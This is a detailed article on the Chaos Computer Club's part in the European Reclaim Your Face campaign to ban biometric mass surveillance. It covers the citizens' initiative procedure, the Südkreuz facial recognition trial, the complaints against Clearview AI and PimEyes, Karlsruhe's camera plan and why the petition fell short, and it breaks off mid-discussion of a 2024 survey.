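# The Chaos Computer Club in the Reclaim Your Face campaign against biometric mass surveillance

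## What the campaign asked for and how it was set up

Reclaim Your Face is a campaign by European civil society groups, including the German hackers' association Chaos Computer Club (CCC), for an EU-wide ban on biometric mass surveillance. This means the use of facial recognition and similar techniques on people in public spaces without a target, or with arbitrarily chosen targets. The campaign's official petition to the European Commission needed a million signatures and fell far short. Three months before the deadline, the campaign's counter showed 70,864. The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, prohibits some of the uses the campaign opposed and allows others under conditions.

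The Chaos Computer Club describes itself as Europe's largest association of hackers. It holds events and publishes, and it also lobbies and campaigns on surveillance, privacy and data security. According to the broadcaster DW, it has been a registered non-profit association since 1986 and has local chapters mostly in Germany's larger cities. The club belongs to European Digital Rights (EDRi), the Brussels-based network that led the campaign and had 44 member organisations at the time.

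Facial recognition software converts the image of a face into a template, a numerical representation of its features, and compares that template with others on file. EDRi's guide *Remote biometric identification* (2023) distinguishes verification, which checks a person against their own stored template, from identification, which checks a person against a database of many people. The risk of a false match grows with the size of the database. In a public place, the software has to scan everyone who comes into view to find even one wanted person, and much of the argument about a ban depends on this fact.

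### The coalition and the CCC's place in it

The CCC was one of the twelve groups that launched the campaign on 12 November 2020, but not one of the seven that announced it in the Reclaim Your Face press release. Those seven were EDRi, Access Now, the Hermes Center (Italy), Homo Digitalis (Greece), Bits of Freedom (Netherlands), Iuridicum Remedium (Czechia) and the SHARE Foundation (Serbia). The press release listed the CCC further down among the "other organisations involved", with Privacy International, ARTICLE 19, the Panoptykon Foundation (Poland) and La Quadrature du Net (France). EDRi's launch article, *Campaign “Reclaim Your Face” calls for a Ban on Biometric Mass Surveillance* (2020), described national actions in Italy, Greece, Serbia, the Netherlands and Czechia, but none in Germany.

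The coalition grew from 22 groups by 11 January 2021 (EDRi, 2021) to 39 by 17 February, the day signing opened (EDRi, *New ECI calls Europeans to stand together*, 2021). Much of this growth came from outside digital rights. EDRi explained in *ReclaimYourFace activates the public and civil society to ban biometric mass surveillance* (2021) that it wanted anti-racist, LGBTQI+ and migration groups at the front because marginalised communities already bear most of the surveillance.

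The campaign's website eventually listed 76 organisations, of which 22 led the movement and 54 were "campaign partners". The CCC was one of the 22 leaders. The partners included Amnesty International, Football Supporters Europe and Chaos Computer Club Lëtzebuerg, a separate hackers' club in Luxembourg. Political parties and members of the European Parliament who supported the campaign were listed separately.

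"Lead organisation" was the campaign's own label and had no standing in EU law. The petition's legal representatives were two individuals, Diego Naranjo, EDRi's head of policy, and Riccardo Coluccini. The money declared in Reclaim Your Face's *Why a European Citizens' Initiative* came from EDRi and, in one small payment, from the German group Digitalcourage. The CCC is not listed as a representative or a funder. A list of payments does not show unpaid work, however, and in *Online Premiere of the Short Film "Reclaim Your Face"*, published on the club's own website, erdgeist (2021) described the CCC as involved in the initiative.

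### How a European Citizens' Initiative works

The petition was a European Citizens' Initiative (ECI), a procedure with fixed stages under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2019/788 on the European citizens’ initiative* (2019):

1. At least seven EU citizens, living in seven different member states, form a group of organisers and send the Commission a text.
2. The Commission has two months to decide on registration. It must refuse a text that is manifestly abusive or contrary to EU values. If part of the text manifestly falls outside the Commission's power to propose laws, the organisers get two months to amend it.
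3. The organisers collect statements of support, the legal name for signatures, for up to 12 months. Signatories supply personal data that national authorities can check: in Germany a full name, address and date of birth, in many other countries an identity number. For this initiative the Commission extended the period to 1 August 2022 because of the pandemic, which made about 17 and a half months.
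4. The total must reach one million, and at least a quarter of the member states (seven of 27) must each reach a national minimum. That minimum is the country's number of seats in the European Parliament multiplied by the size of the whole Parliament. With 96 German seats out of 705 in January 2021, Germany's was 67,680.
5. National authorities verify the signatures, if they wish by random sample, and certify how many are valid.
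6. The organisers submit the certified initiative. The Commission must meet them within a month, and Parliament must give them a public hearing within three. Within six months the Commission must publish its conclusions, the action it intends to take, if any, and its reasons.

A million signatures would have required the Commission to meet the organisers and answer in writing, but not to propose a law. Nor would they have required Parliament and the member states to pass one. *Commission Admits Initiative against Biometric Mass Surveillance* (Wahl, 2021) explains that the Commission could choose whether to follow the request but had to give its reasons either way. EDRi's guide *Who, What, Why* was less precise, describing the ECI as a process "legally binding on the European Commission" under certain conditions, although only the duty to meet and reply was binding.

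Below the threshold there is no such duty. The organisers are not allowed to submit the signatures for verification, and the Commission closes the file. EDRi also chose this tool because a large number of signatories from one country might sway that country's members of Parliament, or its government, in the negotiations on the AI Act, even if the campaign did not reach a million signatures.

### What the Commission would not register

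The organisers submitted their first text on 15 October 2020, four weeks before the public launch. On 11 November, the day before the launch, the Commission told them that it could not register the whole text. Besides requesting a new law, they had invited the Commission to adopt a recommendation (non-binding advice to governments), open infringement procedures (action against a member state that breaks EU law) and carry out comprehensive research. But an ECI can ask only for a proposal for a legal act, according to the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 7.1.2021* (2021). The organisers sent an amended text on 7 December, and the Commission registered it on 7 January 2021.

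In *Ban Biometric Mass Surveillance*, the EDRi paper behind the demand, Jakubowska and Naranjo (2020) argued that biometric mass surveillance was already illegal under EU law and that governments were getting away with it. They called for enforcement through infringement proceedings and court action. The European Citizens' Initiative (ECI) procedure does not allow such requests, so the petition had to leave them out and ask for a new ban on something its drafters considered already illegal.

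The registration also did not cover four accompanying measures in the annex: guidance for member states, an end to research funding for these technologies, prior notification of data protection authorities, and a legal role for the EU's ethics guidelines on AI. The Commission said it could take some of them into account if it ever drafted a law. It named guidance, the data protection authorities and the ethics guidelines, but not research funding.

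EDRi considered the registration significant because many politicians and analysts had said that such a ban lay beyond the EU's powers. Wahl pointed out that the decision concerned only admissibility, not substance. Both are right, but EDRi's point needs qualifying. The Commission did name two treaty articles that could serve as a legal basis for such a law, Article 16(2) on data protection and Article 114 on the internal market. However, it tested only whether the request *manifestly* exceeded its powers, and a proposal can pass that test and still fail later in court. Registration also did not commit the Commission to supporting the idea.

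### What the text would have prohibited

The campaign's central demand was that the Commission prohibit "indiscriminate or arbitrarily-targeted uses of biometrics which can lead to unlawful mass surveillance". In *Secretive. Unlawful. Inhumane*, the campaign counted fingerprints, voice, gait and typing rhythm as biometrics, as well as faces.

"Indiscriminate" describes a camera that processes whoever walks past. "Arbitrarily-targeted" extends the ban to systems that single out a group without suspicion against its individual members. Jakubowska and Naranjo had earlier written of "untargeted" processing, a term that did not neatly fit iBorderCtrl, an EU-funded trial of automated lie detection for travellers at the border. Although iBorderCtrl did not scan passers-by, the two still counted it as mass surveillance, partly because it was not directed at specific people of lawful interest. "Arbitrarily-targeted"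 would cover it. However, the organisers did not define "arbitrary", and the Commission kept only "indiscriminate" when it summarised the request in its decision.

The proposed ban would apply to "public or private entities", so it would cover supermarkets as well as police forces. It would prohibit development as well as use, including deployment "even on a trial basis". Including trials mattered in practice because the Italian city of Como had tested a face recognition system for months before the data protection authority made the city stop, and a regional government in France had presented facial recognition at the gates of two schools as an experiment.

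The organisers specified where the ban should apply in the annex rather than in the objectives. They asked for a ban on biometric identification, profiling and related processing "in public or publicly-accessible spaces (including online)". Publicly accessible spaces include private property that anyone may enter, such as shopping centres and stadiums. The word "online" extends the proposed ban to companies that collect photographs from social networks to build face databases, as Clearview AI did.

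Applied to concrete cases, the wording gives answers of very uneven clarity.

The ban does not cover unlocking one's own phone. The phone compares its owner with the owner's stored template and uses nobody else's data. Jakubowska and Naranjo explicitly excluded this case.

Suppose police cameras in a railway station scan every traveller and compare each face with a watchlist of suspects. The campaign clearly meant to ban this, and EDRi calls it mass surveillance however short the list, because the system scans everyone. A police lawyer could still argue that the watchlist is a form of targeting, or point out that the registered text prohibits systems only "insofar as" they can lead to unnecessary or disproportionate interference with rights. The organisers tried to rule out such arguments in the annex by calling this interference "inherently" disproportionate. But Jakubowska and Naranjo's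 safeguards for police uses that would remain possible had included transparent criteria for putting people on a watchlist. They seem to have had some lawful watchlist in mind, but it is not obvious which.

There is serious doubt about whether the petition would ban searching protest footage for one suspect. Suppose the police have a photograph of a person suspected of a serious crime and run software over a recording of a demonstration to find that person. The search is targeted in that it seeks one person, and the 2020 paper left room for targeted police use given individual suspicion, a clear legal basis, independent authorisation and several other safeguards. But it is also indiscriminate, since the software must scan every demonstrator's face. The petition does not specify which of these criteria applies, and it does not separate live from retrospective identification. By 2023, EDRi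 classed facial recognition on protest video as remote biometric identification and wanted all such identification in publicly accessible spaces banned, live or retrospective, without exceptions. Someone who signed in 2021 could reasonably have thought they were supporting something narrower.

### Why a new ban, and the case for regulated use

The GDPR already prohibits, in principle, the processing of biometric data to identify people, but the organisers objected to its exceptions. For instance, a company or council may invoke consent, although someone who has to cross a station cannot meaningfully refuse. The GDPR also does not govern police work, which falls under the Law Enforcement Directive. That directive permits biometric processing where it is strictly necessary and national law authorises it, so a government that wants facial recognition can try to pass a law allowing it.

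Under these rules, authorities and courts judge systems one at a time, often after somebody has installed them. EDRi likened this to "whack-a-mole" in *10,000 people demand a ban on biometric mass surveillance* (2020), because other Italian cities tried to introduce similar systems after the ruling against Como. An explicit ban would be easier to apply, since regulators would not each have to argue over necessity and proportionality. The weak point is enforcement, because the existing data protection authorities would presumably have to police the ban, and Jakubowska and Naranjo themselves blamed part of the current problem on those authorities being underfunded.

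EDRi reported that Margrethe Vestager, the Commissioner then responsible for digital policy, saw no need for additional biometric regulation. The more durable opposing position is to accept new rules but regulate police use instead of abolishing it. The Commission took this line in its AI Act proposal of April 2021. The proposal would have banned live identification by police in public spaces, with exemptions for purposes such as searching for specific potential victims of crime or preventing terrorist attacks. CDT Europe (2023) criticised these exemptions as broad. The ban would not have covered retrospective identification. The Commission reasoned that the extra time before a search allows the police to reduce the risks, but campaigners replied in Euronews (2023) that it does not restore the anonymity of the people in the footage.

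A defender of regulated use would say that proportionality depends on the case. Finding an abducted child may justify scanning a station for an hour, while finding a shoplifter does not, and a judge can tell the two apart. The campaign had two answers. The first was that scanning itself harms every passer-by, whoever the police are looking for, so a warrant for one suspect does not protect the rest. This is a judgement about what privacy in public is worth, and better safeguards cannot settle it. Better accuracy cannot settle it either, since Jakubowska and Naranjo held that a system that never erred could be worse than one that did. The second answer was that cameras and software installed for rare emergencies remain available for other purposes afterwards. This is a prediction, and strict limits with real oversight might prove it wrong.

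Europe's data protection authorities have supported the campaign's position only in part. In 2021 their joint board called for a general ban on automated recognition of people in public spaces. In later guidelines on policing, it asked each country to provide a legal basis for facial recognition. Biometric Update's *EU data watchdog publishes guidelines on facial recognition in policing* described this approach as softer, though the board still considered remote identification in public "highly undesirable". The board may have retreated less than this suggests, because the 2021 call was advice on a law still to be written, while the guidelines had to work with the law in force.

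## What the Chaos Computer Club contributed

Much of the CCC's work on facial recognition predates the campaign. The club criticised a police trial of the technology in 2018, and one of its members, Matthias Marx, began a case against Clearview AI in January 2020, ten months before Reclaim Your Face launched. The campaign later publicised his case. During the signature period, the club's Karlsruhe chapter opposed a local camera project, and the club promoted the campaign at its events.

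### The trial at Berlin Südkreuz

From August 2017 to July 2018, Germany's Federal Police tested facial recognition on live video at Berlin's Südkreuz railway station. The Deutscher Bundestag's *Ergebnisse des Pilotprojekts zur biometrischen Gesichtserkennung am Bahnhof Berlin Südkreuz* (2018) describes the trial in the government's answers to questions from the Left party. Systems from three manufacturers compared the faces of passers-by with a database of volunteers, 312 of them in the first phase. The volunteers carried transponders, which gave the police a separate record of who had walked past. The database held good photographs for the first six months and stills from the station's surveillance cameras for the next six, to imitate the poorer pictures police often have of wanted people.

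In October 2018, Interior Minister Horst Seehofer announced that the system had proved itself well enough for broad use. According to DW's *German controversy over video surveillance* (2019), the ministry put the hit rate at 80% and false matches at one person in 1,000. The CCC replied that the results were "not convincing" and had been deliberately embellished.

AlgorithmWatch's *Atlas der Automatisierung* summarises the club's objections, one of which was that the 80% hit rate came from all three systems combined. On average, a single system found only 68.5% of the volunteers in the first phase. This is a fair objection to the headline figure, although the Federal Police did consider running several systems together in practice. They accepted that this would also produce more false matches, because an error by any one system would raise an alarm. In the second phase, the combined false-match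 rate was 0.34%, more than three times the ministry's figure of one in 1,000. The ministry may have paired the hit rate of three systems with the false-match rate of one.

The club also objected to the number of innocent people the system would flag. At 90,000 passengers a day, a false-match rate of 0.67% gives 603 false matches, hence the "around 600" a day that the Left party and AlgorithmWatch both cite. The government replied that 106,000 people pass through the station daily but that the test cameras filmed only about 26,000 of them. The answer therefore depends heavily on which number one uses, and even more on how the police combine the systems:

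| Test setting | Hit rate | False-match rate | False matches a day among 26,000 people | Among 90,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First phase, combined system | 76.7% | 0.67% | 174 | 603 |
| Second phase, a match by any one system counts | over 80% | 0.34% | 88 | 306 |
| Second phase, the systems must agree | about two thirds | 0.00018% | one in three weeks | one in six days |

If five of the 26,000 people who passed the cameras in a day were wanted, the middle setting would give the police about four correct alarms and 88 false ones. A false-match rate well below 1% can therefore still mean that almost every alarm is wrong, because so few of the people filmed are wanted. More cameras make this worse, since each gives the software another chance to make a mistake. The Federal Police themselves projected 1,020 false matches a day for 15 cameras and 15,000 people.

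The police and the government did not consider this a serious obstacle. They argued that the system would only raise alarms and that an officer would compare the two pictures before anybody acted, so an innocent traveller would notice nothing. This may well be right for most false matches, but the government admitted that the trial had not tested this step. It also saw no reason to expect different results in real operation.

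The result in the last row of the table is a better reply to the CCC. If the police act only when the systems agree, false alarms nearly disappear, but the police miss about a third of the people they are looking for. That result comes from the second phase, however, when the systems matched people against pictures from the same station's cameras. The Left party suspected that this made the task easier. The government disagreed, arguing that other stations have similar cameras.

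Third, the CCC complained that the volunteers did not represent the population in age, sex and origin. The government answered that the volunteers reflected the station's users, since any adult who used it regularly could sign up. But the government gave no breakdown by age, sex and skin colour when the Left party asked for one.

The figures support the charge of flattering presentation better than the club's stronger charge of manipulated results, because the critics could take much of their evidence from the police's own final report. The CCC also cannot claim to have stopped the technology at Südkreuz. When the government answered in November 2018, it had not yet decided whether to introduce facial recognition. In early 2019, the railway company Deutsche Bahn cancelled the next round of tests, on recognising objects and unusual behaviour, for financial reasons.

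The false-match argument is also somewhat at odds with the campaign that followed. It weakens as the software improves, whereas EDRi's case for a ban was meant to apply even to software that never made a mistake.

### Matthias Marx's complaint against Clearview AI

Clearview AI's customers can upload a photograph of a stranger and find other pictures of the same person online, with links to where they appeared. On 20 January 2020, two days after the *New York Times* revealed the company's existence, Marx asked it what data it held on him and enclosed a photograph. The company asked for a government-issued ID. Marx ignored the request, but in February Clearview sent him search results with two photographs of him. He then complained to the Hamburg data protection authority that the company was processing his biometric data without consent.

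The authority turned him down on 5 March, arguing that the GDPR did not apply. As Marx and Dahi (2020) explain in *Clearview AI and the GDPR*, the regulation covers a company with no EU office only if it offers goods or services to people in the EU or monitors their behaviour there. The Hamburg authority thought Clearview did neither. It added that it would have to look again only if somebody used Clearview in the EU, and that it knew of no such case. About a week earlier, leaked documents had listed more than 2,200 Clearview customers in at least 27 countries. It later emerged that Swedish police had tried the software at a meeting with Europol, the EU's police agency.

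Marx asked the authority to reconsider, and in March it opened a preliminary investigation. Clearview largely ignored the authority's first questionnaire. In August the authority ordered the company to answer 17 questions, with a penalty of €10,000 for each one it left unanswered, and Clearview replied in September. In the meantime, the company had sent Marx a second set of results without being asked. These included eight photographs of other people and showed that Clearview had kept the search photograph it claimed to have deleted.

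In January 2021 the authority opened formal proceedings and concluded that Clearview had no legal basis for its biometric profile of Marx. EDRi's *How to Reclaim Your Face From Clearview AI* (2021), a guest article by the CCC and the Austrian privacy organisation noyb, explains the authority's reasoning. Clearview had argued that it did not monitor anyone and only provided a "snapshot" of photographs on the internet. The authority answered that the results covered a period of time and that the database linked each photograph to its source and related information. It also considered that customers could use the results for profiling. This means that a company that collects faces cannot escape the law simply by leaving the profiling to its customers.

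The order was much narrower than the reasoning. The authority told Clearview to delete Marx's biometric profile, the template computed from his face, but not the photographs it had collected of him. Software can compute a new template from a photograph. The order also did not cover anyone else in the database, although their templates were presumably just as unlawful. Each of them would have had to complain separately. Noyb had argued that the Hamburg authority had the power to impose a general ban, which would have required Clearview to stop processing the faces of people in the EU altogether, but the authority did not impose one.

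The case helped the campaign by giving other complainants a decision to cite and by supporting the argument that authorities dealing with one complaint at a time cannot stop a practice affecting millions. Credit for the case belongs to Marx, and partly to noyb for the legal arguments, rather than to the coalition.

### The cameras on Karlsruhe's Europaplatz

In November 2020 the news site Netzpolitik.org reported that the city of Karlsruhe wanted to install cameras on the Europaplatz, a central square, with software that would detect conspicuous behaviour. The city gave its reasons in *Durchführung des Projekts „Erprobung einer innovativen Sicherheitstechnik am Europaplatz“* (2021). In a 2018 survey, residents had said they felt unsafe on the square, and some had asked for surveillance. The square did not meet the conditions in police law for ordinary police cameras, so the city turned to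 the energy company EnBW, which offered a free three-year trial of its system SAVAS DS+.

The system was supposed to avoid the legal problem by never recording an identifiable person. Its sensors would capture the scene at 16 millimetres per pixel, making a face 16 centimetres wide only about ten pixels across. Stadt Karlsruhe (2021) explained to its IT commission that software would then cut out each person's outline and place it in an older photograph of the square. A program would analyse the silhouettes' behaviour and raise an alarm if it detected signs of trouble. EnBW's staff would probably view the images, and the municipal order service or the police would respond.

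Entropia, the CCC's chapter in Karlsruhe, objected to the claim of anonymity. It sent four freedom of information requests and learned that there was no contract yet and no planning documents. On 17 May 2021, the day before the council voted, it sent the councillors a statement. Marx summarised its arguments for the CCC in EDRi's *New win against biometric mass surveillance in Germany* (2021). Entropia argued that the figure of 16 millimetres per pixel did not guarantee anonymity, because people who came closer to the camera than expected would appear in more detail and might remain identifiable. It also objected that the state data protection authority had not audited the system. It argued that private employees should not take over police tasks and that social problems call for outreach work and education instead of cameras.

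Both sides oversimplified the dispute about the audit. The city told councillors that the authority agreed that the system collected no personal data. The city and the authority had certainly been in contact. Stadt Karlsruhe's *Anonymisierte Videoüberwachung im öffentlichen Raum* (2020), a letter about the project, records that the authority first took a negative view and that EnBW then reworked the system. But in reply to a freedom of information request, the authority wrote that it had no file on any assessment of SAVAS DS+. The city's data protection officer had told it that the system would collect no personal data, and the two had agreed to inspect the system together once the trial was running. The Left group on the council quoted this reply in DIE LINKE.-Gemeinderatsfraktion's *Prüfung des Pilotprojekts am Europlatz mithilfe SAVAS DS+ des Unternehmens EnBW* (2021), an enquiry prompted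 by Entropia's statement. When asked, the city conceded in Stadt Karlsruhe's *Prüfung des Pilotprojekts am Europaplatz mithilfe SAVAS DS+ des Unternehmens EnBW* (2021) that it did not know what the authority had examined. So the authority had given an opinion, but nobody could point to a technical test behind it. Entropia was right about this and had found a real weakness in the proposal.

The council voted 23 to 23 on 18 May, and the tie defeated the trial that the city administration wanted. One councillor had withdrawn because of a conflict of interest. The minutes, Stadt Karlsruhe's *Niederschrift 25. Plenarsitzung des Gemeinderates* (2021), record the opponents' reasons. The Greens cited the CCC's point that technology cannot solve social problems, and they expected crime to move to neighbouring squares. The liberal FDP and the Left objected to surveillance by a private company, and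 the Left also complained that the system had no security certificate. Councillors from several parties wanted better lighting first. The conservative CDU and the Social Democrats considered a limited trial with pixelated images harmless. The mayor, Frank Mentrup, called himself a bitter opponent of ordinary video surveillance but saw this as closer to a research project.

The campaign says the city buried the project "after the intervention" of the CCC. The order of events is correct, but it is hard to say how much the intervention changed. Councillors used arguments from Entropia's statement in the debate, and an FDP councillor described a letter that all the groups had received the day before as an important statement. But the FDP had announced its opposition in committee two weeks earlier, and one of the Green speakers said he had opposed the plan from the beginning. Because the vote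 was tied, the statement could have decided the outcome by persuading a single councillor, but the minutes do not identify anyone it persuaded. Marx noted that only the tie had stopped the project "for now".

It is also debatable whether this was a victory against *biometric* surveillance, because the system was meant to analyse behaviour without identifying anyone. If the silhouettes were anonymous, it would have processed no biometric data in the campaign's usual sense. If Entropia was right about the resolution, the word "biometric" fits better. The trial never began, so nobody tested this.

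### The film and the talks

The CCC also publicized the campaign. Alexander Lehmann's short film *Reclaim Your Face* premiered at the club's online congress in December 2021, about ten months into the signature period. Speakers also discussed the campaign at the congress and at MCH2022, a hacker camp in the Netherlands in July 2022, shortly before signing closed. It is unknown how many signatures the film and talks brought in. People who attend such events probably needed little persuading, but they could pass the message on.

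A coalition led by EDRi launched Reclaim Your Face, though some trade-press coverage has wrongly credited Marx. The mistake is understandable because the campaign retold Marx's case prominently. Reclaim Your Face's *Workplace, public space* appears on a page with an article headed "How he reclaimed his face from ClearviewAI". Marx was a complainant and wrote and spoke for the CCC.

### The PimEyes complaint

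PimEyes is another search engine for faces, but anyone can use it. According to *No tolerance for biometric mass surveillance* (kantorkel, 2026), the company behind it has been based at various times in Poland, the Seychelles, Belize and Dubai. The Hamburg data protection authority received a complaint about PimEyes in July 2020, while the Clearview case was still open, and closed the PimEyes case in November 2025. On 30 April 2026, noyb filed a lawsuit against the authority with the CCC's support and Marx as the claimant.

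According to the CCC, the authority considered PimEyes unlawful but closed the case because it suspected that it could not enforce any measures against the company. This account comes from an opponent in court and may be incomplete. If it is accurate, the case is strong evidence for the CCC's claim that authorities do not enforce existing law. The authority concluded that PimEyes was violating the GDPR, without needing a new prohibition, but the club says it did not even try to act on that conclusion.

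The authority's worry is understandable, because a regulator in Hamburg can fine a company in Belize but would find it harder to collect the money or switch off the servers. However, the same authority had threatened Clearview, an American company with no EU office, with penalties and got answers to a questionnaire. Answering a questionnaire is a much smaller step than closing a business, but it suggests that action against PimEyes was worth trying. The CCC also wants action against the companies that provide services to face search engines, and some of those companies may be easier to reach than PimEyes.

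The PimEyes case gives weaker support to the campaign's demand for a new law. If existing law cannot be enforced against PimEyes, an explicit EU ban would face the same problem. A ban would help more where the offender is a public body within the EU and the dispute is about what the law permits. *CCC calls for ban on biometric surveillance in public spaces* (linus, 2024) reports that the club described such cases to a committee of the German parliament in June 2024, saying that police were increasingly using biometric surveillance without a legal basis. A police force cannot relocate outside the EU, and an explicit ban would make it harder for the force to argue that its use of biometric surveillance was lawful.

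## Collecting the signatures: the result and why it fell short

The petition closed on 1 August 2022 with less than 8% of the million signatures it needed. Reclaim Your Face's closing statement, *Goodbye ECI, hello AI Act negotiations!* (2022), put the total at "almost 80 thousand", and the news agency Pressenza (2024) later gave it as 78,092. The Greek partner Homo Digitalis has claimed more than 250,000, which cannot be right for this petition alone but may include signatures from others.

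No authority checked the total. According to Reclaim Your Face's *Privacy Policy*, the campaign sent no signatures to the Commission because it had missed the target, and it has since deleted all the signatories' data. Nobody can now look for duplicates or invalid entries, so the number of valid signatures may have been somewhat lower.

### How the count rose

Signing opened on 17 February 2021, and by 28 February the counter on the Reclaim Your Face website stood at 31,284. This figure probably does not include people who had backed the campaign only before the ECI opened, of whom EDRi's *Looking for a New Years' Resolution?* (2021) had reported almost 13,000 in mid-January. On 10 March, EDRi's *#ReclaimYourFace and help prevent the end of privacy as we know it!* (2021) thanked more than 34,000 people for signing the formal ECI, and an email from Reclaim Your Face (2021) specified that they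 had signed since 17 February. If the counter had included the 13,000 earlier supporters, the ECI would have had only about 18,000 signatures at the end of February and would have nearly doubled in ten days to reach 34,000. More likely, many early supporters signed again as soon as they could, which would also help explain the fast start.

The table also includes the counts for June and October 2021 from Reclaim Your Face's *Our voices have been heard* and other campaign news, the counter's figure for May 2022, and Pressenza's final figure. The daily averages are approximate because some of the counts are rounded.

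| Date | Signatures | Average per day since the previous count |
|---|---|---|
| 28 February 2021 | 31,284 | 2,600 (since opening) |
| 10 March 2021 | over 34,000 | 270 |
| 21 June 2021 | over 55,000 | 200 |
| October 2021 | over 61,000 | 55 |
| 2 May 2022 | 70,864 | 50 |
| 1 August 2022 | 78,092 | 80 |

To reach a million signatures, the campaign needed about 1,900 a day over the whole period. It exceeded that rate for the first twelve days, when it collected 40% of its eventual total, and then averaged about 90 a day until the end. At that winter's pace, it would have had around 67,000 signatures by the original deadline of 16 February 2022, so the extra five and a half months added roughly 11,000.

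Fewer than 10,000 people signed between October and May, so the film and the talks at the CCC's December 2021 congress, including Jakubowska's *Reclaim Your Face!*, can have brought in no more than that number of signatures during this period.

### The German signatures

Almost 30,000 of the signatories were German, according to the closing statement. That is about 38% of the total. Germany has less than a fifth of the EU's population, so this looks like a strong result for the CCC, Digitalcourage and Digitale Gesellschaft, which led the German campaign.

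But Germans sign a lot of ECIs. According to the European Citizens' Initiative Forum (2025), an EU website for organisers, they supplied 31% of the verified signatures for the eleven initiatives that had succeeded by then, and 22% for unsuccessful initiatives since 2020. Germany's share of the Reclaim Your Face signatures was higher than both figures, but by less than it exceeded Germany's share of the EU population. It is impossible to tell how much of this is due to the CCC, because the German total does not separate the three groups' signatures.

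The German total was also less than half of the country's national minimum of 67,680. Reaching the minimum would have taken about 127 German signatures a day, but the campaign averaged about 56. If people in every member state had signed at the German rate, the EU total would have been only about 160,000.

### How the campaign collected them

The campaign relied on newsletters, supporters sharing its posts, and street collection. At first, people could sign only online. Paper forms followed in July 2021. Once pandemic rules allowed it, the campaign trained more than 80 volunteers from over seven countries in the issue, data protection, and how to approach strangers. Volunteers then collected signatures in Germany, Italy, Greece, Czechia and Portugal. The German groups worked with more than 16 organisations and held over 14 events. They also coordinated posts on Twitter and held peaceful demonstrations.

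The campaign also sought publicity in other ways. In the "Paper Bag Society" challenge, people filmed themselves going about their day with a bag over their head, to show how absurd it would be to have to hide from cameras. The campaign also released an explanatory video in the Sinti language and offered 200 places at a free online screening of *Coded Bias*, a documentary about facial recognition.

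These efforts were too small to reach the target. To make up the missing 922,000 signatures, 80 volunteers would each have had to collect more than 11,000. Signing picked up in the last three months, when groups held street collections in Milan, Turin, Rome, Athens and Prague, but this period brought in fewer than 3,000 more signatures than the winter's pace would have. Some of those may have come from people rushing to meet the deadline, or from paper forms that the website's counter had left out.

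### Why it fell short

European Citizens' Initiatives usually fail. *15 years of the European Citizens' Initiative*, from the Polish foreign-policy institute PISM, counts only 12 successes among 127 registered initiatives. The most plausible explanation for the size of this campaign's shortfall is that the coalition quickly ran out of people it could reach directly and had no good way of reaching others, on a subject few people consider a priority.

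According to the campaign's closing statement, its 76 organisations represented "over half a million supporters". Even if all of them had been eligible EU citizens and had signed, the petition would have had only a little over half the signatures it needed, so the campaign also had to persuade many people who were not already supporters.

Many initiatives do this with targeted advertising on social media, where the platform uses personal data to choose who sees an advertisement. Reclaim Your Face refused to use it. A campaign against profiling people could hardly have used it without looking hypocritical, and EDRi acknowledged at the time that the refusal put the campaign at "an extra disadvantage". According to the closing statement, all six ECIs that had reached a million signatures by then had used such advertising. Even if this is true, it does not show that advertising made the difference,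 because EDRi also wrote that most other ECIs used it, and most of them failed. The campaign would also have needed money for advertisements. If it had spent its entire declared budget on them, it would have had about five cents for each missing signature.

That budget was €46,786, of which EDRi gave €44,786 and Digitalcourage €2,000. The last payment that Reclaim Your Face lists dates from 1 August 2021, a year before signing closed. Other initiatives declared very different sums:

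| Initiative | Declared funding | Reached a million? |
|---|---|---|
| Save Cruelty Free Cosmetics | €2,160,614 | yes |
| Good Clothes, Fair Pay | €730,516 | no |
| End the Slaughter Age | €565,202 | no |
| End the Cage Age | €392,000 | yes |
| Right2Water | €140,000 | yes |
| Reclaim Your Face | €46,786 | no |
| Stop Vivisection | €23,651 | yes |
| Stop Finning | €17,360 | yes |

The eleven initiatives that had succeeded by March 2025 declared a median of €282,858, about six times what Reclaim Your Face declared. But three of them declared less than Reclaim Your Face, and the later figures from the European Citizens' Initiative Forum (2026) include a successful initiative against conversion practices that declared nothing. So initiatives can succeed with a small budget or fail with a large one. The declared sums are also a poor measure of resources, since they leave out volunteers' time.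 An initiative with a large membership, or a cause that people already feel strongly about, may not need to pay for publicity.

Asking for personal data is a more complicated explanation, but the identity numbers that 18 member states require do seem to put people off. The European Citizens' Initiative Forum (2023) compared countries' signatures on initiatives that used the Commission's own collection system between January 2020 and May 2023. In all nine countries that require an address and date of birth, signatures came to at least 0.42% of the population. Of the 18 that require a number, only Malta and Slovenia reached that level, and the figure for Poland and Czechia was 0.04%. Wealth alone does not explain the pattern, because the figures were also low in Sweden (0.11%) and Austria (0.14%), which require a number. However, other differences between the countries may matter, and the requirement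 can be overcome. Hungary also requires a number but had the second-highest rate of signatures for successful initiatives.

The reform proposals on citizens-initiative.eu include dropping identity numbers and collecting email addresses on the main form. Reclaim Your Face was also hampered because it could contact only the signatories who entered their details in a separate, optional step, so it could not ask everyone who signed to recruit friends.

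But these rules applied to every ECI, including the successful ones. They would explain this campaign's especially poor result only if people who worry about privacy are more reluctant than others to hand over their data. That is plausible, and the campaign evidently expected the objection, since its website first answered the question of why it needed the data. It also told people that its contractor encrypted signatures and that Germany's information security office had checked the system. The early signature count is evidence against a strong effect, however. The earlier call, which asked supporters to add their names, took two weeks to pass 10,000. The ECI gained three times as many in its first twelve days, despite its longer form, though by then the coalition was larger and had a list of supporters to write to.

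The pandemic made street collection harder and delayed the volunteer training, but it cannot have been decisive. The list of successful initiatives grew from six in August 2022 to nine in May 2023. Since national authorities verify signatures only after collection ends, the three new ones, on shark fins, bees and animal testing, must also have collected largely under pandemic conditions. Reclaim Your Face itself collected fastest in February 2021, when it could not yet collect on paper.

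### Did the public want a ban?

In the petition's annex, the campaign cited a survey by the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency as showing that 83% of Europeans opposed sharing their face data with authorities and 94% opposed sharing it with private entities. As the campaign presents them, these figures measure opposition to sharing data, not support for banning cameras that recognise people in public. Someone who opposes sharing their face data with companies might still want the police to scan a railway station for a terrorist.

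In *Regulating AI-Based Remote Biometric Identification*, Kieslich and Lünich (2024) surveyed 983 German citizens online in June and July 2023, about a year after the petition closed. Each participant read one of four scenarios, in which the police used remote biometric identification either live or on recorded footage, and either to prosecute criminals or to secure a public event. Participants then rated from one to five how strongly they supported a ban, compulsory independent testing, and a public register of such systems. They came from a pool of volunteers who do not represent the German population, so the study can show what correlates with support for a ban, but not how many Germans want one.

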